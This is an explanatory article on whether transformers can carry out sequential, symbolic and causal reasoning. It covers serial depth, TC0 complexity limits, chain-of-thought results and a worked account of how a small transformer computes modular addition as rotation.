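# Whether Transformers Can Carry Out Sequential, Symbolic and Causal Reasoning

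## How a transformer computes, and what the claim denies

A transformer is a kind of artificial neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Given a stretch of text, such a model predicts the next piece. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces its answers by repeating that prediction many times.

Critics have long argued that transformers cannot reason, and they tend to combine three separate arguments. The first is that logic needs definite symbols, but a transformer's internal values are continuous numbers. The second is that a procedure needs as many steps as the problem has, but a transformer works in parallel and in a fixed number of steps. The third is that reasoning about the world requires causes, but a transformer learns which words occur together. A finding that settles one of these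 arguments may not settle the others, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how a transformer works.

### From text to the next token

The software first cuts the input text, such as "John loves the girl, so the girl is loved by", into tokens. These are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 entries. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The network also needs information about each token's place in the text, because attention alone would ignore word order. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to.

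A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from some positions to others. A head working at position i multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix to get a query, q_i. With two further matrices it gets a key, k_j, and a value, v_j, from each position j that it can see. It then weights the positions by how well query and key match:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

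Here d is the length of the query, and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. In the example, a head at "by" might form a query that matches the key of the person who loves, and so add information about John at that position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Engineers call this restriction "causal masking", but it is unrelated to reasoning about causes.

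The second part of the layer, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It replaces the position's vector x with x + W₂f(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and f is a simple function applied to each entry, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Roughly, attention brings two items together in one vector, and the feed-forward block computes something from the pair.

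A large model stacks dozens of such layers, and one run through all of them is called a forward pass. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. A small program then picks a token (ideally "John"), appends it to the text, and starts the next pass.

### What happens at once and what happens in order

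Older recurrent networks processed a text word by word, and each step depended on the one before. The transformer removed this dependence so that hardware could process all positions at the same time, and the gain in speed helped make very large models practical. The layers must still run in order, because layer 2 cannot start on a position until layer 1 has computed everything that layer 2 uses there.

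Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. In a transformer with 80 layers, one forward pass allows a chain of about 80 layer steps. A longer prompt does not extend this chain, because an attention head can read from an earlier position only what that position held on entering the same layer. Each transfer of information between positions therefore also uses one of the 80 layers.

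A transformer can carry out more steps in sequence by writing tokens, because each new token enters at the bottom of the network, where the next pass can build on it. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes, which allows a chain of up to 80,000 layer steps. Intermediate steps that a model writes out and then reads back as input are called a chain of thought.

However, a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits back to the first layer (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while a residual stream of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each would hold 128,000. Later passes can still look up what earlier positions held at a given layer, but only from that same layer, so what an earlier pass worked out in layer 80 can reach layer 1 only as a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) build their analysis on this bottleneck in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of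 Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. In practice, a long computation has to be split into steps whose results fit into a few words. This is easy for column addition, where a carry is a single digit, but may be a serious difficulty for a judgement that is hard to put into words.

The figure of 80 also depends on counting layers, and what counts as a layer is somewhat arbitrary. It is unclear, for example, whether the small rescaling between blocks should count as one, or whether an attention block should count as deeper than a single multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers. Adding up n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. They define a network's depth as the fewest successive operations with which any arrangement of reasonable size could compute the same function. The size limit rules out a giant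 lookup table that already contains every answer. Finding that minimum is generally infeasible, so they count the steps in one workable arrangement, which gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps. At the longest text the model accepts, the bound is 11,662.

Their automatic calculator gives a looser bound of 14,856 for the same model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), also using an automatic count, puts the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B at 21,235 for 256,000 tokens. All of these figures are upper bounds on the depth the architecture allows, and a trained model may use far less. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that depth in standard transformers grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the layer count still works as a rough measure.

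The argument from a fixed number of steps applies to the standard transformer but not to some other designs. A recurrent network's depth grows with the length of the text. A transformer can also feed its last vector straight back in as input, without turning it into a token, and its depth then grows with the number of times it does this. Both designs allow much more latent reasoning, meaning intermediate steps that a network computes internally and never writes out.

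### The sequential claim

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known version of that argument in March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that the reasoning in a language model is primitive, and that one can tell because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". Whether the network has 36 layers or 92, each token takes one pass through them. For an answer of a given length, the total computation is therefore the same whether the question is easy, hard or undecidable. People spend longer on harder problems, and LeCun wanted systems that would do the same by adjusting an internal representation of the answer until it scored well and only then putting it into words.

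This is an accurate description of a single pass, and it follows from the design, but it is less accurate for a whole answer. LeCun himself conceded that computation grows with the number of tokens, and the architecture doesn't fix that number in advance. Developers have since trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models can use more computation on harder questions, but they have to pass every intermediate result through the token bottleneck.

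The claim that transformers cannot reason sequentially can mean two things. The weaker version is that a single pass can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, so a model needs more than one pass to solve problems that require more. Mathematicians have made this limit precise with theorems about depth. The stronger version is that a pass contains no ordered steps at all, only simultaneous association. The architecture allows ordered steps, since the layers run in sequence, but experiments must determine whether a trained model uses its layers for successive steps of an argument.

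### The symbolic claim

The case against neural networks as symbol users is much older than the transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn criticized the networks of their day and defended the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. They gave two distinguishing features of a symbol system. First, its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to that structure. For example, a rule that derives P from any expression of the form "P and Q" works the same way on "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" as on "A and B", because it depends only on the form.

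They illustrated the contrast with two small imaginary machines. One has a tape, and whenever "A&B" appears on the tape, the machine writes "A", which is part of the longer expression. The other is a network in which a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". Both machines infer "A" from "A&B". But the "A&B" node has no parts. Its label is there for the human reader, and changing every label would not alter what the network does. So a connection from "A&B" to "A" gives no reason to expect one from "C&D" to "C".

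Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learnt English from a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because each phrase is memorised separately, but native speakers never show this pattern. Fodor and Pylyshyn named this property systematicity and found it in inference too. Nobody can infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying that he and one other person went, or he and three others, but fail to infer it when he went with two. If thoughts share parts and one rule covers them all, a person who has one of these abilities will have the others. A network "tolerates gaps", meaning that it can have all of these abilities or any selection of them. Answering this argument therefore requires naming the mechanism that makes real networks systematic, not just pointing out that they are.

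Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. They insist that the structure of a system's representations causes its behaviour, but they do not require the system to store its rules explicitly. They accept that a network can implement a symbol system, much as silicon does. They also leave open whether symbolic operations happen one at a time or many at once, so a transformer's parallelism is not evidence that it doesn't handle symbols.

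The argument shows that a network's architecture does not guarantee systematicity, but it leaves open whether training can produce it. The nodes in the 1988 examples had no internal parts, whereas a transformer's vectors can hold several pieces of information at once, and attention can carry the same piece to different positions. Researchers can check whether training produces separable roles (the one who loves, the one who is loved) and fillers (John, the girl).

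*Systematicity redux* sets out a dilemma for defenders of networks: either the network fails to explain systematicity, or it explains it by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one. The second outcome defeats a rival theory of the mind, but it would still answer the narrower question of whether a transformer can reason with symbols, since the network would be implementing a symbol system.

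Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, continued the criticism in the era of deep learning. His book *The Algebraic Mind* breaks symbol manipulation into separate hypotheses, which *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates as the claims that the mind applies operations to variables and extends them freely to new instances, has structured representations, and distinguishes individuals from kinds. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, describes a test of the first hypothesis, in which a simple feed-forward network learns to copy binary numbers from even examples such as 0010, 1000 and 1010. People see at once that the rule is to copy the input. The network copies new even numbers such as 1110 correctly, but it typically answers 0010 when given 0011 and 1110 when given 1111, because the rightmost output was always zero in training.

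The result is clear, but it does not apply directly to transformers. That network has separate weights for each digit, so what it learns about the left digit does not carry over to the right, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A transformer may still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Marcus makes this broader criticism when he describes "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. His examples come from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Given a problem in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, it answered seventeen. These examples are dated, but his standard, the systematic and reliable use of what a system knows, is still fair.

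Zhang (2025) makes a more recent and more sweeping version of the claim in *Comprehension Without Competence*, a manuscript under review when it appeared. Zhang argues that attention can bring the operands of a calculation together but cannot generate new values, and that the feed-forward blocks, which must generate them, can only fit patterns and cannot carry out exact symbolic operations. In the lead example, two models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, correctly explained how to compare decimals but also said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. The thesis covers only the network itself, without external tools or written reasoning aids. Because it is a claim of impossibility, one exact mechanism inside a transformer would refute its general form.

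Much of this dispute depends on which of two senses of "fuzzy" is meant. Internal values can be graded, taking any number between 0 and 1, for example, instead of only true or false. Answers can also be unreliable, changing from right to wrong when a question is reworded. A system can have either property without the other. The voltages in an ordinary computer are graded, but its circuits push them towards two levels so dependably that the arithmetic is exact. A printed table of wrong sums contains only discrete symbols, yet its answers can't be relied on. The mistake over 9.11 shows unreliability, but it doesn't show that graded values caused it. Also, whenever a transformer writes a token, it rounds its internal state to one of 100,000 discrete items, so a written chain of thought consists of symbols regardless of the form of the vectors behind it.

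### The causal claim

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, raises a different objection. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. They cannot by themselves show what would happen if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste, because past price rises took place in other conditions and customers would react to the new one. More records of the same kind would not solve this. However sophisticated a system is, it stays at the level of association if it optimises some property of observed data without reference to the world outside the data.

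Learning to predict the next token from text looks like a clear case of learning from associations alone. The objection concerns the training signal rather than layers or vectors, so it would apply equally to a symbol machine of unlimited depth that learnt from the same data in the same way. Its weak point, when applied to language models, is its premise about the data. Sales records contain only purchases, but text also contains reports of experiments, instructions with their results, and people's explanations of why things happened. A system that learns from these may have more than associations to work with, and the theory alone does not settle whether it does.

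"Causal" has two senses here. In the first, an internal state is causal if it brings about later states and, eventually, the output. This is what Fodor and Pylyshyn require of symbolic structure. In the second, which is Pearl's concern, a system reasons causally if it can work out what causes what in the world, for example that rain causes mud and not the reverse. A thermostat is causal only in the first sense, because its internal states cause the heating to come on but it does not reason about causes.

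### Probes, circuits and interventions

To study a model's internals, researchers often begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from the network's internal vectors. They run the model on thousands of sentences, record the vector at some layer for each one, and label each sentence with the fact they want to detect, such as who loves whom. They then train the classifier on some of these examples and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that the information is present in an accessible form, and comparing layers shows where it first appears. But high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information. Like the node labels of 1988, what the probe finds may be meaningful to the person reading it without having any effect on the computation.

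In this field, a circuit is a set of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as two attention heads that fetch two numbers and a feed-forward block that combines them. (In complexity theory, the word means an arrangement of elementary gates.) Researchers look for the components that contribute to an answer, work out what each one does, and check whether the resulting account predicts the model's behaviour, ideally including its mistakes. This is more informative than a probe because it explains how the model produces its answer. Zhang suspects that supposed arithmetic circuits are only well-coordinated pattern matching. This suspicion is meaningful only if arithmetic circuits and pattern matching would behave differently on some inputs, and the natural ones to test are those far from the training data.

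An intervention is an edit to the internal vectors during a run. Suppose a model is given "Peter loves the girl, so the girl is loved by" and is about to output "Peter". The experimenter replaces part of the vector at "Peter" with the corresponding part from a run about John. If the answer becomes "John", that part of the vector plays the role the hypothesis assigns to it. The output must change in the particular way the hypothesis predicted, because damage almost anywhere will change it somehow.

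These tools make the bolder sequential claim testable. It would be wrong if an intermediate result appeared in the middle layers and editing that result changed the final answer to match. This finding would not refute the claim that a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps. That claim would gain support if accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew and recovered when the model could write the steps down.

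High scores alone are weak evidence of symbolic reasoning, because a large enough table of memorized answers would also score well. Better evidence against the claim that transformers can't reason symbolically would be internal parts that an experimenter can swap between roles with the right effect on the answer, or a single mechanism that stays exact over the whole range of inputs, including new ones. Evidence for the critics' claim would be a drop in accuracy when only the names or numbers change, or the discovery that the model contains a separate partial rule for each familiar kind of case.

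The causal claim is the hardest to test by examining a model's internals, since intervening on a vector can show that the vector affects the output but not that the model reasons about causes. The useful tests are questions about invented systems, where the model can't recall the answer from memory and where acting on a variable has a different result from observing it. A model that answers these correctly when the variables have meaningless names is doing something beyond association, the first level of Pearl's hierarchy. If it succeeds only when the wording is familiar, it is probably repeating what people have written about causes.

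## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

The weaker sequential claim is that a single forward pass can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps. This claim covers every possible setting of a transformer's weights, so establishing it takes a mathematical proof rather than tests on trained models. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. It proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in a class named TC0.

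### The class TC0

Complexity theorists define TC0 by circuits of gates, each of which turns input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant bits to a majority gate's inputs turns it into a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if at least k of the original inputs are 1, for any chosen k.

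A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it under two limits. The longest path from input to output must stay below some fixed number of gates, however long the input is. The total number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some power of n, such as n². Merrill and Sabharwal also require one simple program to be able to generate the circuits for all lengths. Otherwise the circuits for different lengths could have nothing in common, and the class would include problems that no algorithm can solve.

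One example is parity, the question of whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A person would go along the list and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1, which takes n dependent steps for n bits. A threshold circuit can instead test at the same time whether the count of 1s equals each odd number k, using one gate for "at least k", one for "at most k", and an AND gate that combines them. A final OR gate outputs 1 if any test succeeds. The circuit is three gates deep for any list length.

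Attention does something similar. A head that gives equal weight to all positions computes an average over the whole text, and a feed-forward block can compare that average with a threshold. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) sketch how proofs of this kind work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The proofs replace each part of each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, then stack the circuits. Because the number of layers does not grow with the input, the total depth does not grow either.

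The precision condition allows each internal value about log n bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens, which is enough to store a position or a count. Real models are more restricted because they use the same number of bits at every length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such models fall into AC0, the smaller class without majority gates. AC0 does not contain parity, so these models can no longer count once the input is long enough.

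Three further conditions limit how the theorem applies to chatbots. It concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it does not rule out a solution at any particular input length. It concerns only solutions that are correct on every input. It also does not cover a model that reads back its own output.

Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that takes a written description of any TC0 circuit and an input, and evaluates the circuit without error. They specified the weights in a proof rather than training them, but the construction shows that the architecture allows a transformer to follow explicit logical rules exactly.

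### Five cups and an unproved conjecture

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of rearrangements, each stating where every cup goes. The problem is to find where the cups end up. With two cups, this would be easy for a TC0 circuit, since only the parity of the number of swaps matters. The order of the rearrangements also matters when there are five cups, and no known method of counting solves the problem.

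David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in the class NC1. Circuits for NC1 have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow in proportion to log n. Barrington showed that a simple circuit of fixed depth can translate any NC1 problem into a list of rearrangements of five objects. If TC0 circuits could track the cups, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

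Less has been proved than popular accounts of the theorem suggest. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, without relying on a conjecture, that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC0. But as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, it remains open whether TC0 equals the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a power of n. So in cases like this one, the claim that a particular everyday problem lies outside TC0 is well supported but unproven.

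Checking whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent is closer to what people normally mean by logic. Horn clauses are rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a natural way to check them is to apply one rule after another until nothing new follows. Merrill and Sabharwal list this problem among those that the transformers they study cannot solve perfectly, assuming that TC0 is smaller than polynomial time.

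### Arithmetic that fits in a few layers

Accounts of these theorems often overstate what transformers cannot compute. Li and colleagues note that TC0 contains multiplication, division and the addition of n numbers at once. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, note that it also contains sorting. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Oracle, states that transformers of fixed depth "cannot, for instance, compute multi-digit addition", which is wrong as a statement about TC0.

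A circuit can work out all the carries in an addition at the same time, although people learn to work them out one by one from right to left. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right has digits that sum to 10 or more and every column in between sums to at least 9. In 3,476 + 2,528, the units sum to 14, the tens to 9 and the hundreds to 9. The circuit can therefore compute the carry into the thousands directly from the digits in the other three columns, without first computing the carries into the tens and hundreds. It then adds each column's digits and carry to get 6,004.

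Once small fixed circuits have classified the columns, one AND gate for each pair of columns and one OR gate for each column are enough to find the carries. The number of gates grows roughly with n² and the depth stays constant, so adding two numbers does not require majority gates. A sorting circuit does use them, comparing all pairs of items at once and counting how many items are smaller than each one, which gives each item's place in the order.

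Addition does not need a depth that grows with the number of digits, so the depth theorem doesn't explain why a language model adds two long numbers wrongly in a single pass. The model may have learnt a poor method, or its layers may be too few or too narrow for numbers of that size.

### Composing in pairs

Even where the required depth does grow, it may grow very slowly. Take eight functions f₁ to f₈, each of which a computer must apply to the result of the one before. Applying them in order takes eight steps, and combining them one by one into a single function takes seven. A parallel machine can instead combine neighbours:

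- Round 1: f₁ with f₂, f₃ with f₄, f₅ with f₆, and f₇ with f₈.
- Round 2: the first two results with each other, and the last two with each other.
- Round 3: the two remaining functions.

The machine still performs seven combinations, but at most three of them have to happen one after another. A list of n functions takes about log₂ n rounds, so a million functions take 20.

In the cup example, if one rearrangement moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, and the next moves the cup in place 3 to place 2, together they move the cup in place 1 to place 2. The combined rearrangement is also a table with five entries, and a machine can compute it before working out where any cup is. The functions can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

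The same method works for every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states, so the functions for neighbouring symbols can be combined in pairs. Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that transformers can simulate such automata with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with input length. They call these solutions "shortcuts" because the network reaches the final state without passing through all the earlier ones in order.

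This makes the cup example matter less in practice. A large model has dozens of layers, and 20 rounds would be enough for a million rearrangements. If each round took two or three layers, an 80-layer network could process the whole list in one pass. The TC0 theorem still holds, because any fixed number of layers would fail on a long enough list, but that list could be longer than anything a user will ever type.

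Pairing works only if the machine can write down the combined functions. A rearrangement of five cups takes five numbers to write down. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so a table of what two of its instructions do together could need 2¹⁰⁰ rows. No shortcut to logarithmic depth is known for the Horn clauses either. Li and colleagues call both kinds of problem "inherently serial", but tracking cups requires only slowly growing depth, while these harder problems may need a depth close to the number of steps.

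Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, tested whether training finds solutions that use doubling. In their task, the network must follow a series of backward hops through a string of letters. In "baebcabebdea" the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The b before that one is followed by c, so the second hop leads to c. The researchers proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. Once every position stores where one hop leads, the network can look up the hop stored at that destination to find where two hops lead. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight.

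Sanford and colleagues then trained transformers of two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. The four-layer network performed well up to 4 hops, the five-layer network up to 8, and the six-layer network up to 16. The attention patterns also matched the intermediate results in the proof. They also proved that a recurrent network needs k layers for the same task unless its internal vectors are very large, so parallel attention is an advantage here even though the task looks like a chain.

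Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, derived limits for a similar task. The network receives a starting number and shuffled pairs such as (2, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 4), and must follow the chain for a given number of steps. Their bounds on the number of steps L layers allow are 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, which gives three to four steps for three layers and 31 to 121 for six.

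These numbers follow from assumed rules about how information moves. In the first layer, the position holding the second number of each pair also receives the first. In every later layer, a position receives everything stored at any earlier position with which it shares a number. Joining its stretch of the chain to one other stretch doubles the length, and if the pairs are in a favourable order, the position can extend its stretch at both ends and triple the length. The upper bound is halved because a network that starts from the middle of a chain also collects links that lead backwards, which do not help.

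The rules place no limit on how much a position can store, but real vectors have a limited size. With three layers, accuracy on three-step problems was 9.6% for vectors of 64 numbers and 99.6% for vectors of 512. It fell to 46.1% on four-step problems and 25.1% on five-step ones. With the pairs in a suitable order, the network solved four steps but still not five, as the upper bound predicts. The bound therefore describes these small networks well, but it is not a reliable guide to networks with 80 layers, where it would allow more than 10²³ steps and require positions to store as many links. Sanford and colleagues avoid this storage problem by keeping only the latest destination at each position.

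### What written steps add

A chain of thought takes a transformer outside the conditions of the TC0 theorem, because the model now reads its own output. How far this raises the limit depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the central results, and Kolaitis and Sengupta collect them with later ones. For an input of length n and precision of about log n bits, they are:

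| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | The task of any finite automaton, including the five cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can solve |

The positive results for n steps and for powers of n assume a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention head averages over only the best-matching positions and the network can rescale selected parts of a vector.

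Li and colleagues illustrate the gain with a construction in which a transformer simulates a circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each the output of one gate. Position information specifies the next gate and which two earlier values feed into it. Attention fetches those values, a feed-forward block computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. The model can then use all its layers again for the next gate. The construction uses a separate set of position vectors for each input length, so it proves that suitable weights exist, but not that one trained model would have them.

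Log n steps add nothing because a circuit can try every possible chain of that length at the same time and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it. If each token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of log₂ n tokens has only n possible versions. A chain of n tokens has 2ⁿ, too many for a circuit of the permitted size to try.

The same team trained small transformers on the five-object problem in three ways. Some learned to give only the answer. Others learned to write the running arrangement after each step and read it back. A third group, the control, learned to output the running arrangement at each position in the input without reading it back, so it received the same extra information in training as the second group but gained no extra serial depth. Only the networks that read back their steps did well. The others mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing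 one of five places.

The control group succeeded at moderate lengths on sums modulo 7, a problem inside TC0. The theory predicts this difference, which is hard to explain if written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from. The test was somewhat artificial, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps and checked whether the network predicted every next step, instead of letting it write the whole chain alone.

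The state of the cups also fits through the token bottleneck. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so the state takes 7 bits to encode, and a token can carry 17.

Many short chains of thought cannot always replace one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model must decide which of two points in a network is connected to a given starting point. One chain of polynomial length can solve it by following the links one at a time. But a majority vote over many chains of constant length is a TC0 computation, so under another standard conjecture its accuracy stays close to chance.

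### What training finds

The theorems about what transformers can solve show that suitable weights exist, but training may never reach them. For example, a small circuit can compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s), but the answer depends on every bit. On random inputs, a network that uses all but one of the bits still does no better than guessing, so training has little partial success to build on.

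Abbe and colleagues developed this idea into a general barrier. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, it suggests that transformers can efficiently learn a chain of thought only if each step is local, meaning it depends on a constant number of earlier entries. Writing out a running parity meets this requirement because each step needs only the previous result and one new bit. The barrier concerns how difficulty grows with length, so short cases can still be learnable. Li and colleagues report that even one-layer networks were enough for parity in their experiments. Sanford and colleagues trained on a mix of problems with few and many hops, which may have helped their networks find the doubling method in stages.

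Huang and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn to solve a problem that lies outside TC0 if the usual conjecture holds. They showed that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little at a time, trains a one-layer transformer to correctly track rearrangements in short problems by writing out its steps. The trained network also solves much longer problems if exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with the turns of a dial. But if the task is to track one object under rearrangements, the network only solves problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

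The difference arises because many rearrangements send object 2 to place 4, so several parts of the input resemble the relevant one and draw attention away from it. The researchers showed that the network can overcome this by training on its own solutions, roughly doubling the length at each stage. The proof shows that gradient descent can produce a step-by-step procedure for such a problem. It covers only a very small network and an artificial language, so it does not show that a large language model learns this way.

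### Smooth functions and sharp rules

Yuan and colleagues offer a second argument that does not depend on depth. They write that neural networks compute continuous functions, while the output of symbolic rules can change abruptly. For example, a carry changes from 0 to 1 as soon as a column's sum reaches 10. A continuous function has to pass through the values in between, so it must either blur the boundary or become extremely sensitive near it. They also argue that errors compound. If one step has an error of ε and each step can magnify an incoming error by a factor M greater than 1, the error after k steps may reach about Mᵏε. With M = 2, the error could grow about a millionfold in 20 steps.

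The first part of the argument fails for whole-number inputs. Let s be the sum of a column's digits and its incoming carry, and let r(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, a function that feed-forward blocks commonly use. Then the outgoing carry is

r(s − 9) − r(s − 10)

This function is continuous, but it is exactly 0 when s is 9 or less and exactly 1 when s is 10 or more. It takes intermediate values only between 9 and 10, where no column sum falls.

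Errors do not have to accumulate, either. Suppose that s arrives with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. The function 2r(s − 9.25) − 2r(s − 9.75) is 0 up to 9.25 and 1 from 9.75 onwards, so it still returns the exact carry. The formula Mᵏε gives only an upper limit on the error, based on the steepest part of the function, and a network that keeps its values on the flat parts has much smaller errors. Digital electronics relies on the same principle. Rounding to a token also removes small errors, but it cannot correct a wrong choice of token.

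The survey's stronger evidence comes from experiments in which transformers made errors at carries and failed on numbers longer than those in training. These are failures of learning, but they do not show that continuous functions are the cause. Yuan and colleagues also treat then-current models' low scores on very hard mathematics problems as a sign of intrinsic difficulty. But such models write long chains of thought, so their scores do not measure what one pass can do.

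The argument is stronger for attention, because attention weights are never exactly zero and small weights on many irrelevant positions add up. If one position is the right match and scores 10 higher than all the others, its weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n − 1), which is 96% in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 2% in a text of a million. Any fixed gap in scores therefore becomes too small as the text grows, and a network trained only on short texts may never have learned a larger one. However, the gap needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length, and increasing it from 10 to 17 would restore the 96% in the million-token text.

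## Exact modular addition from continuous values

Hand-picked weights can make a continuous function compute an exact carry, but that does not show that training finds such weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it does so. Modular addition starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The sum of 100 and 20 modulo 113 is 7.

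### Old pairs first, new pairs much later

The network reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and predicts the sum at the equals sign. It has one layer, with four attention heads, a residual stream of 128 numbers and a feed-forward block of 512 units. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token whose vector starts out random, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 comes after 56, or that the tokens stand for numbers.

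There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. After about 1,400 passes over the training pairs, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) discovered and named the pattern in which a network starts to answer unseen cases correctly long after it has fitted its training data. In one example, a transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the full table. It fitted that half in under 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half. The delay was longer with less training data. One task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which is a single step of the cups problem. When networks trained on about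 25 to 30% of the table for this task, removing each further 1% of the table increased the training time by 40 to 50%. On some operations, the networks never generalised within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even when given up to 95% of the table.

### Addition as rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered treats each number as an angle. For a chosen frequency k and modulus p, the number a becomes the point on a circle with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in order. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further around than the one before.

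Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates to work with, but two school identities give the coordinates of the summed angle. Writing w for 2πk/p:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network compares this point with the point for every candidate answer c. The comparison gives cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, so the score of c is, apart from a weight on each frequency,

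Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Take p = 5, one frequency k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. Each number is 72° further round than the last, so 3 lies at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The identities give −0.81 for the cosine of the sum and 0.59 for the sine, which is the point at 144°, the place of the number 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
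| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5.

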